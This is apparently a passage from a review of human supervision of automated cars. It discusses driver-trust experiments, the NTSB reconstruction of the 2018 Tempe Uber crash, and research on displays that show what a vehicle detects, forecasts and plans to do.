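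In the second experiment, 16 participants first read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise. If they looked away for too long, a warning appeared on the dashboard. After 15 minutes the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did nothing until it steered itself back, 8 to 18 seconds later. The rubbish bag appeared 15 minutes after the drift. The car neither braked for it nor gave a warning, and five participants drove into it.

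The third experiment added better training. Sixty participants took a half-hour class, most of them between one day and two weeks before the drive. The class covered almost exactly what would happen on the drive, including that the car does not detect objects on the road and that the driver has to brake or steer around them. Half the participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and a message appeared if they let go for more than five seconds. The car again did not respond to the object.

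| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on the road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

In the last two experiments, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The reminders did change where people looked. Between 10 and 15 seconds before reaching the object, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for drivers in the first experiment. But seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on groups had their hands on the wheel at the time.

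The study had no group that met the object without any training or reminders in a car that would not brake, so we can't tell how many crashes the class and the reminders prevented. It also had no group that drove manually, so some of these drivers might have hit the object even when driving manually. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers using hands-off Level 2 automation made their first manoeuvre significantly later when a hazard developed than those driving manually, with less time left before a collision.

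### Expectation or inattention

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what drivers expected the car to do. Some drove into a rubbish bag with their eyes on it and their hands on the wheel, which does not fit the usual explanation that people stop watching. In interviews, the drivers who crashed mostly said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go round the bag. Another pointed out that the car "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". When asked to rate from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, drivers who crashed averaged 6.2 and those who didn't averaged 3.8.

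Like the driver in Novakazi's hypothetical example, these drivers had watched the car keep its distance from a moving vehicle, but they had learned nothing about stationary objects from that. They had been warned about those in the class, but the drive was more recent and more vivid. The second group also learned little from the lane drift, since almost a third of them hit the bag 15 minutes later. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers may quickly regain their trust, or that seeing one kind of failure doesn't prepare them for another.

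In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used videos of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 who crashed braked, a third of them never touched the wheel, and only about half tried to steer. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust, while none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 0.8 seconds later than low-trust drivers, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 m in that time. About 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had read the manual or taken the class.

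Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with the theory of predictive processing, in which the brain keeps predicting its sensory input and acts when the prediction fails. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows faster and faster. Someone driving manually brakes when it grows more than they are comfortable with. Someone who expects the car to brake predicts that the growth will stop shortly, so they tolerate more of it. The theory also fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which a car ahead braked and adaptive cruise control silently failed to respond. Drivers using adaptive cruise control braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

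Inattention still played some part. Pipkorn and colleagues report that, in a further analysis, 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the 30 minutes before. In the third experiment, about half of the drivers who crashed looked away in the last 15 seconds, a larger share than among those who avoided the object. Expectation and attention are hard to separate, since a driver who is sure that the car will cope has less reason to watch. High trust was not enough to cause a crash, as 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

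The trust ratings are also weaker evidence than they look, because drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just hit a rubbish bag has a reason to say that they trusted the car. Some participants said that it was a controlled test and that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had chosen not to intervene. People would probably be less relaxed about a real stopped van. Even so, the videos show drivers reacting late while looking straight ahead, which inattention alone can't explain.

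### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed second by second what the car's software had computed. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is one of the most detailed public accounts of a car hitting a person it had detected.

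The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, which had been in control for 19 minutes. A single operator was there to watch the road and take over from the driver's seat in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and the woman was crossing from its left, away from any crosswalk. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away.

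| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it forecast she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the two forecasts |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
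| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

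By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, so that the car would not brake violently for hazards that weren't there. It relied on the operator to brake if the hazard was real, but the car gave her no signal when the pause began. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, as the car started to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

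While the car was driving, a tablet on the centre console showed the operator the car's route and movement. It did not show the object that the sensors had been tracking for more than five seconds, or that the software kept changing how it classified the object. The car began to slow slightly about 1.5 seconds before the impact, but only because its route turned right at the next junction, so an operator who felt the slowing could have mistaken it for a response to the woman.

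An alarm would have had to sound much earlier to be useful. From that speed, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as the road allowed needs about 42 m to stop. When the software recognised the emergency, the car had about 22 m left. Showing the operator the unidentified object to the left, seconds before the software treated it as a danger, could have warned them in time.

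However, a better display would probably not have saved the woman, because the operator was not watching. The operator looked down towards the bottom of the console six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She spent 34 percent of the time looking down there while the car was moving on public roads. NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her personal phone, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations.

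So the Tempe operator was not looking at the road, unlike most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish track. The system's past reliability may still have contributed. She had completed this route 73 times with the system on, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. She had also taken over 19 minutes earlier, when the system sounded an alert before switching itself off. Such experiences could lead anyone to expect an alert whenever they need to take over, though the NTSB's reconstruction cannot show what she believed.

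After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Both changes are improvements, but they also made the experience of Uber's other operators out of date, because a car that had never braked hard at the last moment now did. Software updates can also make owners' experience of ordinary cars out of date.

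### What drivers of current systems report

Drivers of Level 2 cars on sale today describe both kinds of error. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) draws on interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. They described an object on the road that was missing from the car's display, a car that turned towards a waiting pedestrian, and a car that accelerated towards a train after the display of its surroundings had vanished. In the complaints to the US regulator about Teslas running red lights, the car also failed to stop when the driver had reason to expect it to.

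These accounts can't be used to estimate how often such events happen, because drivers remember a car that accelerated towards a train and forget the many junctions where nothing happened. People who agree to talk about their Tesla may also differ from other owners. Estimating a rate would require recordings of ordinary trips in which drivers also said what they had expected. The Mercedes study came closest to this, but it had only six drivers.

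The Tesla interviews also show how an unexpected manoeuvre can lead to an unintended takeover. One user explained that when Full Self-Driving Beta "jerks the steering wheel with your hands on it", the resistance of the driver's hands is enough to switch the system off. The driver then has to deal with the manoeuvre and, at the same moment, realise that they are now steering.

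## Displays of what the vehicle detects and forecasts

The tablet in Uber's test car did not show the operator the object that the sensors were tracking. A detection display would have marked it, along with every other object the car had detected. A forecast display also shows what the car expects each object to do. Either display can reveal an error before the car acts on it, but only if the driver knows how to interpret a mark that is missing or keeps changing.

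### What a mark can reveal

The simplest mark is a box around an object. It can appear in a picture on the dashboard or in an augmented-reality overlay, where windscreen graphics seem attached to things on the road. A box around the van shows that the car has detected something there and roughly how big it is. A label such as "vehicle" adds the class, which matters because software may forecast different movements for different classes, as Uber's did for the woman in Tempe. Coloured segmentation gives each class its own tint, so the driver can also see the outline that the software has worked out. If the tint covers only half the van, the driver can see the mistake, which a box might hide.

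Segmentation colours show neither distance nor speed, and basic segmentation does not separate objects of the same class. Three people standing close together appear as one patch of colour, so the driver can't tell whether the software has detected three people or two.

If a display marks everything the car detects, a driver who sees colour on every pedestrian but one has reason to think the car has missed that person. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, expected people to treat an unmarked object as undetected. They therefore proposed colouring all the objects that matter for driving, including those visible only through the side windows. If a designer keeps the view tidy by marking only the objects that affect the car's path, the driver can't tell whether the car missed an unmarked pedestrian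 or detected them and judged them irrelevant.

Looking for pedestrians the display has failed to mark is also tedious. If a car detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians, a driver who passes 50 on each trip will come across an unmarked one every two trips on average. Drivers can't notice a missing mark on a person they can't see, so if a van hides a pedestrian from both the driver and the cameras, the display doesn't help.

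If the cameras detect a pedestrian hidden from the driver by a van, the mark seems to be on the side of the van. A detection display could help most in this situation, but the driver can't check whether the mark is correct. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Woide and colleagues, which found that showing detected vehicles builds trust only when people can verify them, and that showing vehicles that don't exist undermines trust. A driver who has seen several false marks may well ignore the one for the hidden pedestrian.

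### Colouring the street

Engineers have no standard for colouring detected objects. Colley, Eder and colleagues, at Ulm University in Germany, reviewed 157 papers on segmentation and found no common scheme among the 50 that included a coloured example picture. The Ulm displays use blue for vehicles, red for pedestrians and cyclists, and yellow for signs. These colours only identify the class of object, but people can read more into them. In a later Ulm study, one participant liked the red for "signaling that the car perceived them as a risk", although the software had not assessed them as a risk.

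In the first of two online experiments in the 2021 paper, 32 people watched five videos, each about 50 seconds long, of the same simulated ride through a city. One video had no marks. In the other four, the colours marked either road users alone or road users and signs, and appeared either on a tablet in the centre of the car or directly on the objects, as if on the windscreen. People found the windscreen display less mentally demanding than the tablet, where they had to match a small picture to the street. They rated their own situation awareness higher when the windscreen marked both road users and signs (19.6) than when there were no marks (16.3), and they trusted this version more than either tablet version. The marks in this simulation were always perfect.

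The second experiment used a film of a real ride through the busy centre of Ulm. A neural network coloured the road users and signs, with some mistakes. Forty-one people watched the film with and without the colours, in random order. Self-rated situation awareness rose from 16.6 without the colours to 21.0 with them, while average trust barely differed (3.31 and 3.32) and mental effort did not change significantly. People also rated the car as better at recognising pedestrians, vehicles and signs when they could see the colours, although the colours exposed the network's errors.

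An average can stay the same while individual people change in opposite directions. One participant wrote, "The visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works," and added that they had trusted the car too much without it. The colours flickered when the network was unsure, and the researchers deliberately kept the flicker to show uncertainty. Another participant wanted as little flicker as possible.

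Encouragingly, showing real errors did not raise trust across the board, whereas a display designed only to reassure might. But situation awareness here means how aware people felt. Nobody asked them which pedestrians the network had missed, so the experiment can't show whether they noticed missing marks. The network also did not affect how the car in the film drove, so a missed pedestrian never led to a bad manoeuvre.

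### Clear weather and fog

In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) tested what people had noticed during automated rides. In a driving simulator with projections on several sides, 32 people each took four rides of about three minutes through a virtual city. Children ran out, cars pulled out of parking spaces and other drivers ignored red lights. Two rides were in clear weather and two in fog that limited the view to about 50 m. In each kind of weather, one ride had an explanatory windscreen display and the other did not.

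The display outlined possible hazards in yellow and immediate ones in red. Red arrows on the road showed the direction from which traffic was approaching an intersection, and the number of arrowheads varied with the traffic's distance. Rotating cubes appeared above vehicles whose behaviour mattered, and a bar on the road showed where the car would stop in an emergency. Other panels showed speed limits, upcoming turns, braking and the system's overall confidence.

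At set moments, the simulation froze, the screens went black and participants answered questions such as how many pedestrians they had recognised, why the car had just slowed and what it would do next.

| Average score on the questions | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 50% | 70% |
| Fog | 39% | 65% |

These are large gains. The fog lowered scores significantly only when the display was off, but the declines with and without the display did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that the display protected people against poor visibility.

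Some of the gain comes from the way the test worked. One question was about the directions from which other cars were entering the intersection, and the red arrows showed exactly that. Participants lost no points for naming a harmless object as a threat, which could favour a display that outlines many objects. The simulated car also had perfect information, even in fog. In such fog, the driver in the stopped-van example could not see a van 60 m ahead, so a display that marked it would be very useful. Real cameras lose range in fog too, so the marks would be least reliable in the conditions where the driver most needs them.

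Lindemann and colleagues also compared people's scores with how aware they said they had been. In fog without the display, the two were moderately correlated (0.58). With the display on, there was no significant correlation overall, and in clear weather the people who felt they perceived the most tended to score slightly worse. A display may make people feel aware whether or not they are, which is a reason to be careful with the Ulm results on self-rated awareness.

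### Which objects people want marked

Marking everything on a display produces clutter. In *Explainable Automation* (2020), Wintersberger and colleagues showed 56 people videos filmed from inside an automated vehicle. Participants rated their trust in the vehicle in each situation and picked the objects that a windscreen display should highlight so that they could trust the vehicle and understand its actions. The less they trusted the vehicle in a situation, the more they wanted highlighted. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (2023), Colley, Speidel and colleagues list the themes from the study's interviews: an object's predictability, impact, characteristics, location and visibility, and traffic rules.

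Wintersberger and colleagues conclude that displays should adapt to the person and the situation. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a further reason: in one experiment, the benefit of a windscreen display for situation awareness depended on the complexity of the scene and on how people drove. However, if displays adapt to what people want, someone who trusts the car too much will ask for few marks, and the display will then hide the missed objects from the person who most needs to see them.

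Lindemann and colleagues found a similar tension when they surveyed 51 people before designing their display. Most said they would feel safer with more information, but they did not want to lose their clear view of the road. More than two-thirds wanted the display to mark hazards. The least popular idea was a picture of the area the sensors could cover, and the team dropped it. That picture could have shown drivers that the car's sensors did not cover the space behind the van, which marks on objects can't show.

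### A forecast is several futures at once

Suppose a camera has now detected the pedestrian at the front corner of the van. The display marks them, and the driver then wants to know what the car predicts they will do. The software usually forecasts several possible futures for each road user and gives each one a probability. In an invented example, the pedestrian might wait (0.70), cross (0.25) or turn back to the pavement (0.05).

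Engineers call this kind of forecast a mixture, and write it as

$$p(x) = \pi_1 p_1(x) + \pi_2 p_2(x) + \dots + \pi_K p_K(x)$$

Here $x$ is a place where the pedestrian might be at a given moment, and $K$ is the number of possible futures, which is three in this case. Each $\pi$ is the probability of one future, and these probabilities add up to 1. Each $p_k(x)$ is how likely the pedestrian is to be at that place if future $k$ happens. The formula averages the separate forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its future. For example, suppose a pedestrian who crosses has an 80 percent chance of being in the car's lane two seconds from now, and one who waits or turns back has none. With a 0.25 probability of crossing, the overall chance is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20.

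The software averages the probabilities but keeps the paths separate. After two seconds, a pedestrian who crosses at 1.2 m per second will be 2.4 m into the road, and one who turns back will be 2.4 m the other way. The average position over the three futures is about half a metre into the road, where the pedestrian would not be in any of them.

The planner then has to choose one manoeuvre for all three futures. It might compare holding 50 km/h with slowing to 30 km/h, which adds just under three seconds over 60 m. If the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car can stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h, given the one-second reaction and hard braking assumed earlier.

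| What the pedestrian does | Probability | Result at 50 km/h | Result at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.70 | No delay | 3 seconds lost |
| Crosses | 0.25 | Collision | 3 seconds lost |
| Turns back | 0.05 | No delay | 3 seconds lost |

Slowing always delays the car by three seconds, while holding speed carries a one in four chance of a collision. Slowing is therefore better if a collision is worse than 12 seconds of delay. Anyone would agree that it is, so the car slows even though a crossing is unlikely. If the planner treated a collision as equal to 10,000 seconds of delay, which is less than three hours, it would slow for any crossing probability above 0.0003. Such a planner would slow for almost everyone near the road, so engineers have to find settings that are safe without making the car crawl.

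Some real planners work in much the same way. *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (Wang, Weisswange and colleagues, 2021) describes a motorway planner from the Honda Research Institute Europe. The planner takes the most likely combinations of what the surrounding vehicles might do, finds the best path for each, and scores the paths for safety, comfort and closeness to the desired speed. It then selects the path with the best combination of probability and score.

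A display that shows only the most likely future makes this sensible choice look like an error, because the driver sees a symbol for "waiting" over the pedestrian and the car brakes anyway. A driver who concludes that the car has malfunctioned may press the accelerator. Experience will seem to confirm this conclusion, because the car slows in every such scene but the pedestrian crosses in only one of every four. The driver could come to believe that the car is too cautious, even though its forecasts are good.

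### Drawing uncertainty

Designers can show the other possible futures in several ways. They can draw every path and make the likelier ones thicker, but this soon fills the windscreen on a busy street. They can draw one cone wide enough to cover most of the possibilities, or a single line that changes colour or fades where the forecast is less certain. They can use a third symbol for "unclear", as Colley, Rädler and colleagues did for pedestrians in 2022. Or they can show a single confidence bar for the whole system, as Lindemann and colleagues did, although a bar doesn't show which object is causing the uncertainty.

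The 2023 study by Colley and colleagues compared some of these options. Each of 280 people watched one of 13 versions of a two-minute simulated city ride. One version showed no forecasts. The other 12 showed forecast paths as a line, a double line or a cone, with or without a colour change from blue (certain) to red (uncertain), and with or without fading. None of the 12 differed significantly from the version without forecasts in trust, mental effort or perceived safety. People understood the situation somewhat better without fading, and better with a single line than with a double one, which one participant thought was easy to mistake for headlights.

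The team chose the coloured line for its next experiment. The paper's abstract states that colour conveys uncertainty best, a stronger claim than these results support. According to the body of the paper, no design was clearly best, and the choice was also based on earlier work. With only about 20 people per version, this experiment could easily have missed real differences.

A line that turns red towards its end also shows only that the forecast is less precise further along the path, not that the road user might take a different path altogether. The car slowed at the van because of this second kind of uncertainty. The network in the team's second experiment produced six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds, each with a probability, but the researchers drew only the most likely one, to avoid clutter. In the van example, a display like this would show the pedestrian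 waiting, perhaps with a little red at the edges.

Any display of probabilities also depends on the probabilities being calibrated. If the software gives a group of pedestrians a 0.25 probability of crossing, about a quarter of them should cross. If half of them cross, the car will pass them too fast, and a display that shows the software's probabilities exactly will lead the driver to underestimate the risk too. Calibration is not enough by itself. If one in ten pedestrians near the kerb crosses, software that gives all of them a probability of 0.10 is calibrated but doesn't help the driver tell which ones are more likely to cross.

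Drivers can't easily check whether a display's probabilities are calibrated. If pedestrians are correctly given a 0.25 probability of crossing, there is a 10 percent chance that none of the next eight will cross, and a driver who sees that happen will probably think the number is too high. Engineers can check calibration against thousands of recordings. Colley and colleagues tested their network's paths on a standard set of recordings, where the closest forecast path ended about 4 m from the vehicle's true final position on average. They don't report whether the network's probabilities were calibrated, so a viewer can't know how much the red should worry them.

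### Do people want to see forecasts?

The 2022 study by Colley and colleagues compared displays of all three steps, namely detection, forecast and planned manoeuvre. The researchers recruited 241 people in the United States and excluded 25 who failed attention checks, leaving 216. Each person watched a film of a drive through central Ulm with one of the eight possible combinations of these displays, from none to all three. About 27 people in the final sample saw each combination. The detection display used coloured segmentation. The forecast display put a coloured circle over each pedestrian to show their predicted behaviour and drew arrows for the paths of other vehicles.

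The forecasts did badly.

| Average rating | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (1 to 20) | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| Too much on the screen (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| The car recognises every pedestrian (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| The car steers perfectly (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| I would have driven better than the car (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.3 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Everyone watched the same drive, so the display must have caused the lower ratings for steering. The forecasts also did not make the car's next action clearer to people. Detection displays had little effect on mental effort or overall situation awareness, though people who saw them felt they understood the situation better.

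Colley and colleagues suggest that the circles made people compare their own guess about each pedestrian with the car's. This takes effort, and some of the car's guesses were wrong. People may then have judged the rest of the car more harshly because they thought its forecasts were poor. The researchers interpret the high ratings from people who saw no display as overtrust. They may be right, but they had no independent measure of how good the car was, so they can't show which group's opinion was more accurate.

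It is also unclear what people disliked. The pedestrian forecasts came from a real neural network and included its errors, while the researchers drew the vehicle paths by hand in video-editing software. The display also added symbols to an already crowded scene. People might reject forecasts in general, or only unreliable or cluttered ones.

The second experiment of the 2023 study points towards the last of these explanations. The Ulm team filmed a drive through a calmer town with a research vehicle and used real software to forecast the paths of other vehicles, including parked ones that might pull out. It then analysed answers from 238 people who had watched the film with or without those forecasts and with or without the car's own planned path. This time the forecasts did not increase mental effort. People who saw them rated the car higher for steering (5.9 against 5.5 out of 7) and speed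 control (5.7 against 5.2).

Those ratings call for the same caution as the 2022 ratings. A human drove the car during the filming, so its steering was the same in every version. People's opinion of how well the car forecast other vehicles' movements did not change significantly. The abstract also states that the forecasts improved perceived safety, but the paper's analysis found no significant effect. Showing forecasts seems to have improved people's general impression of the car in this study and worsened it in 2022. Neither study shows that people became better at spotting a wrong forecast.

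The two studies differ in several ways, including the town, the display and the software. The most important difference may be that the 2023 display had no symbols over pedestrians, whose next move is harder to forecast than that of a car in its lane.

### Six rides with flickering symbols

Jansen and colleagues tested whether people get used to imperfect forecasts. Fifty people each watched six eight-minute films, one every morning and evening for three days. The films followed the same 2.5 km route through Ulm, like a commute to work and back. All of them had coloured segmentation, and symbols over pedestrians showed what the network expected them to do. Neither the segmentation nor the symbols showed the car's planned manoeuvre.

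Average trust rose from 3.4 out of 5 on the first day to 3.9 on the third. People also felt safer and found the car more predictable. Mental effort and self-rated situation awareness did not change significantly. In a final ranking, people liked the marks on vehicles best, which the researchers attribute to those marks being more reliable than the pedestrian forecasts.

The 25 people who wrote comments were more critical. Ten of them complained that the marks were wrong or unreliable. One said the symbol changed so often on a single pedestrian that "I'm never sure if he is crossing or not". Others noticed that the display had labelled a statue as a person and missed several people at a bus stop. Nine complained about too many colours or too much flashing, and one reported headaches. Four wanted more information about what the car itself was about to do.

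So trust rose while people were looking at errors. The study had no group that watched the films without the displays, and nothing bad happened on any of the six rides, so familiarity alone could explain the increase. The volunteers who commented may also have been unusually interested. Still, a few comments describe the effect the designers hoped for, in which people grew more comfortable and then became wary again when they saw the system miss lights, people and bicycles after dark.

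Part of the flicker may come from turning a probability into a symbol. Suppose the display switches from "waiting" to "crossing" when the estimated probability of crossing reaches 0.5, and the software's estimates over half a second are 0.49, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.51. The symbol changes three times although the forecast has hardly changed. A designer could make the display switch to "crossing" only above 0.6 and back only below 0.4. This would keep the symbol steady, but the display would take longer to show that a pedestrian is setting off. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 7 m during a half-second delay.

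Some flicker, however, accurately reflects changes in the software's output. In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its classification of the object and its forecast of where the object would go. Smoothing the mark on a display would have hidden those changes.

Participants in all these Ulm studies were asked to imagine themselves as passengers and had nothing to do. The results show what people think of a display, but not whether a driver would notice a missing detection mark and brake. Wang, He and colleagues' 2026 simulator experiment on silent failures did include detection marks for drivers who had to supervise the vehicle.

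### When the driver corrects the forecast

Normally, a driver who sees that the car has missed something can only take over. Wang, Weisswange and colleagues tried a way for the driver to add the missing forecast while the car keeps driving.

In one study, the car's motorway software forecasts when another vehicle will cut in by matching the scene to known patterns, such as a fast car catching up with a slow one beside a gap in the next lane. It misses cut-ins that don't fit a pattern. In one test scene, a van is about to join the motorway from a slip road. A human knows that the van must change lane before the slip road ends, but the software predicts that it will go straight on. A screen shows the vehicles that the car has detected, an arrow beside any that it predicts will change lane, and the car's own planned path. The driver sees no arrow beside the van, looks at the van and presses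 a button.

An eye tracker records where the driver is looking, and the system selects the vehicle closest to that line of sight. It compares angles rather than distances because a small eye-tracking error can correspond to many metres of road far ahead. The selected vehicle turns red on the screen, and the system raises its cut-in probability to 1.0. The rest of the software is unchanged, so the planner still determines the car's response. In the team's test drive, traffic blocked the lane to the car's left, so the car slowed gently and let a van in. Without the driver's input, it braked hard when the van pulled out.

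The screen is there because of an earlier simulator study in which participants looked at a vehicle and said "Watch Out", and the experimenter adjusted the car's driving. The participants found the idea useful but wanted to see the car's forecasts and plans. A driver who cannot see what the car expects cannot tell whether a correction is necessary. Even with the screen, drivers in the new tests sometimes pointed out a cut-in that the car had already forecast, since both the driver and the car had only a few seconds to recognise it.

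Wang and colleagues argue that the driver's input can't compromise safety, because the planner keeps control of the manoeuvre and still responds to its own forecasts. That is plausible for a system that handles every manoeuvre well, but a mistaken input could still make the car brake or change lane for no reason. The driver also can't express doubt, so someone who thinks the van will probably pull out has to tell the car that it certainly will.

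The 2021 paper reports only the team's own drives in a simulator, so it can't show whether ordinary drivers would benefit. Wang, Chu and colleagues went on to evaluate the approach with a real-world automated driving system (*Hybrid Eyes*, 2022).

With this method, the driver can select only vehicles that the car has already detected, and the system treats every selection as a sign that the vehicle will move into the car's path. A driver on the two-lane street who suspects that someone is standing behind the stopped van cannot select that person. Looking at the van and pressing the button would signal that the van was about to pull out.

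## Displays of the planned manoeuvre

The driver on the two-lane street doesn't strictly need to know whether the car has detected the van or predicts that the van will stay, because both matter to the driver only through what the car does next. If the car displays its planned manoeuvre, the driver can compare the plan with the road before they can feel the car slow or turn.

Checking a planned path also takes less searching than checking detection marks. To find an object the car has missed, the driver has to look over the whole street for something without a box, whereas a dangerous plan is visible in the strip of road ahead, where the driver should mostly be looking anyway. The path reflects mistakes from any earlier stage, so it runs into the van whether the cameras missed the van or the software wrongly forecast that it was about to drive off. But the driver can't tell from the path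 which of these has happened. A path that bends round the van also looks the same whether or not the car has detected the pedestrian on the far side.

### Drawing a path on the road

Designers usually draw the path as a line or ribbon that seems to lie on the road, starting at the bonnet and following the planned course. *AR4CAD* (Müller, Colley and colleagues, 2022) uses a row of white chevrons instead. Each chevron points in the direction of travel, so a viewer who sees only part of the path can still tell which way it goes. The team considered having the chevrons also show acceleration and braking, but dropped the idea because it might overload people.

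Without such an addition, a path shows steering much better than speed. Suppose the car is 60 m from the van, and the path covers the next five seconds. The path ends 69 m away if the car plans to hold 50 km/h, and about 48 m away if it plans a gentle stop behind the van. Seen from a driver's eye height of 1.2 m, the two end points are less than half a degree apart, roughly the width of the full Moon. A path that moves 2 m sideways to clear the van shifts by almost two degrees at the van's distance. The driver can therefore easily see that the car will pull out, but may not notice whether it will slow down.

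Designers have tried several ways to make braking visible. Müller and colleagues put a yellow bar across the road where the car planned to stop, with an arrow above it so that people could spot it from further away. When the car planned to join a gap between two vehicles, they marked the gap with a green bar. Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy (2023), in *Is my AV crashing?*, coloured the whole path according to whether the car was going to keep up its speed or accelerate (green), cruise (yellow) or brake (red). Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 simulator experiment on silent failures, drew a see-through green line and shaded the area the car needed for stopping.

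Green is a questionable colour for either purpose. Drivers associate it with permission to go, and a car that failed to detect the van would display a green path leading straight into it.

Drivers may also mistake the displayed path for advice. Müller and colleagues classified 65 augmented-reality graphics from 26 publications and found that about nine in ten gave instructions or warnings to a person who was driving, as navigation arrows do. The rest showed the vehicle's own information or plans. An arrow curving left on the road can mean that the driver should turn left or that the car is about to, and someone who has followed navigation arrows for years might turn the wheel.

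### A path that runs through the van

A path display would help the driver distinguish the car's four possible manoeuvres at the van. If the car is going to stop, the path ends behind the van, and if it is going to pull out, the path bends towards the oncoming lane. If it is going to squeeze past, the path stays in the remaining strip of lane, but shows little about whether the car will also slow down. If the path overlaps the back of the van, the car has not detected the van, has misjudged its position, or expects it to be gone, and in all three cases the driver should brake or steer.

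An automated vehicle's planner keeps revising its path. The displayed path might overlap a stationary van for half a second, then bend away once the software detects that the van is not moving. Drivers who brake at every brief overlap will brake needlessly, perhaps with someone close behind, but waiting to see whether the path changes uses up road they may need for stopping.

A displayed path shows where the car will go, but not where other road users will be when it gets there. This matters more for a pedestrian than for a stationary van. In the NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash, the pedestrian began to enter the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before the impact. Until then, a straight line drawn ahead of the car would have looked clear. To recognise the danger earlier, the operator would have had to notice the pedestrian and predict her movement unaided.

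A hidden pedestrian is an even harder case, because the driver sees nothing in the way of a planned path past the van. The shaded stopping area that Wang and colleagues used might help. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If the shading extends past the front corner of the van, the driver can see that the car could not stop for somebody who stepped out there, and can slow down without knowing whether anybody is there.

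### How far ahead the path has to reach

The earlier calculations for the van assumed a one-second reaction and braking at 8 m/s². More cautious figures suit a supervising driver, whose foot may be resting on the floor. If this driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20.8 m during the reaction and 16.1 m while braking, about 37 m in total. With the van 60 m away, that leaves 23 m, which the car covers in about 1.7 seconds. The driver must notice that something is wrong and decide to act within that time, or within 1.3 seconds to stop 5 m short of the van.

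Wang and colleagues' path reached three to five seconds ahead. At 50 km/h, a five-second path is 69 m long and reaches the back of the van from that distance, which gives an attentive driver 2.3 seconds to notice and decide. A three-second path is only 42 m long, so it doesn't reach the van until the driver has 0.3 seconds left.

The general rule is simple if the car holds its speed. A path that reaches $T$ seconds ahead touches a stationary obstacle $T$ seconds before the collision. The driver uses up the reaction time $t_r$, and the braking distance $v^2/2a$ corresponds to $v/2a$ seconds of travel at the original speed $v$, where $a$ is the deceleration. The time left to notice and decide is therefore

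$$t = T - t_r - \frac{v}{2a}$$

With the same reaction time and braking as before, this gives:

| Speed | 3-second path | 4-second path | 5-second path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.8 s | 1.8 s | 2.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 1.3 s | 2.3 s |
| 100 km/h | Too late to stop | 0.2 s | 1.2 s |

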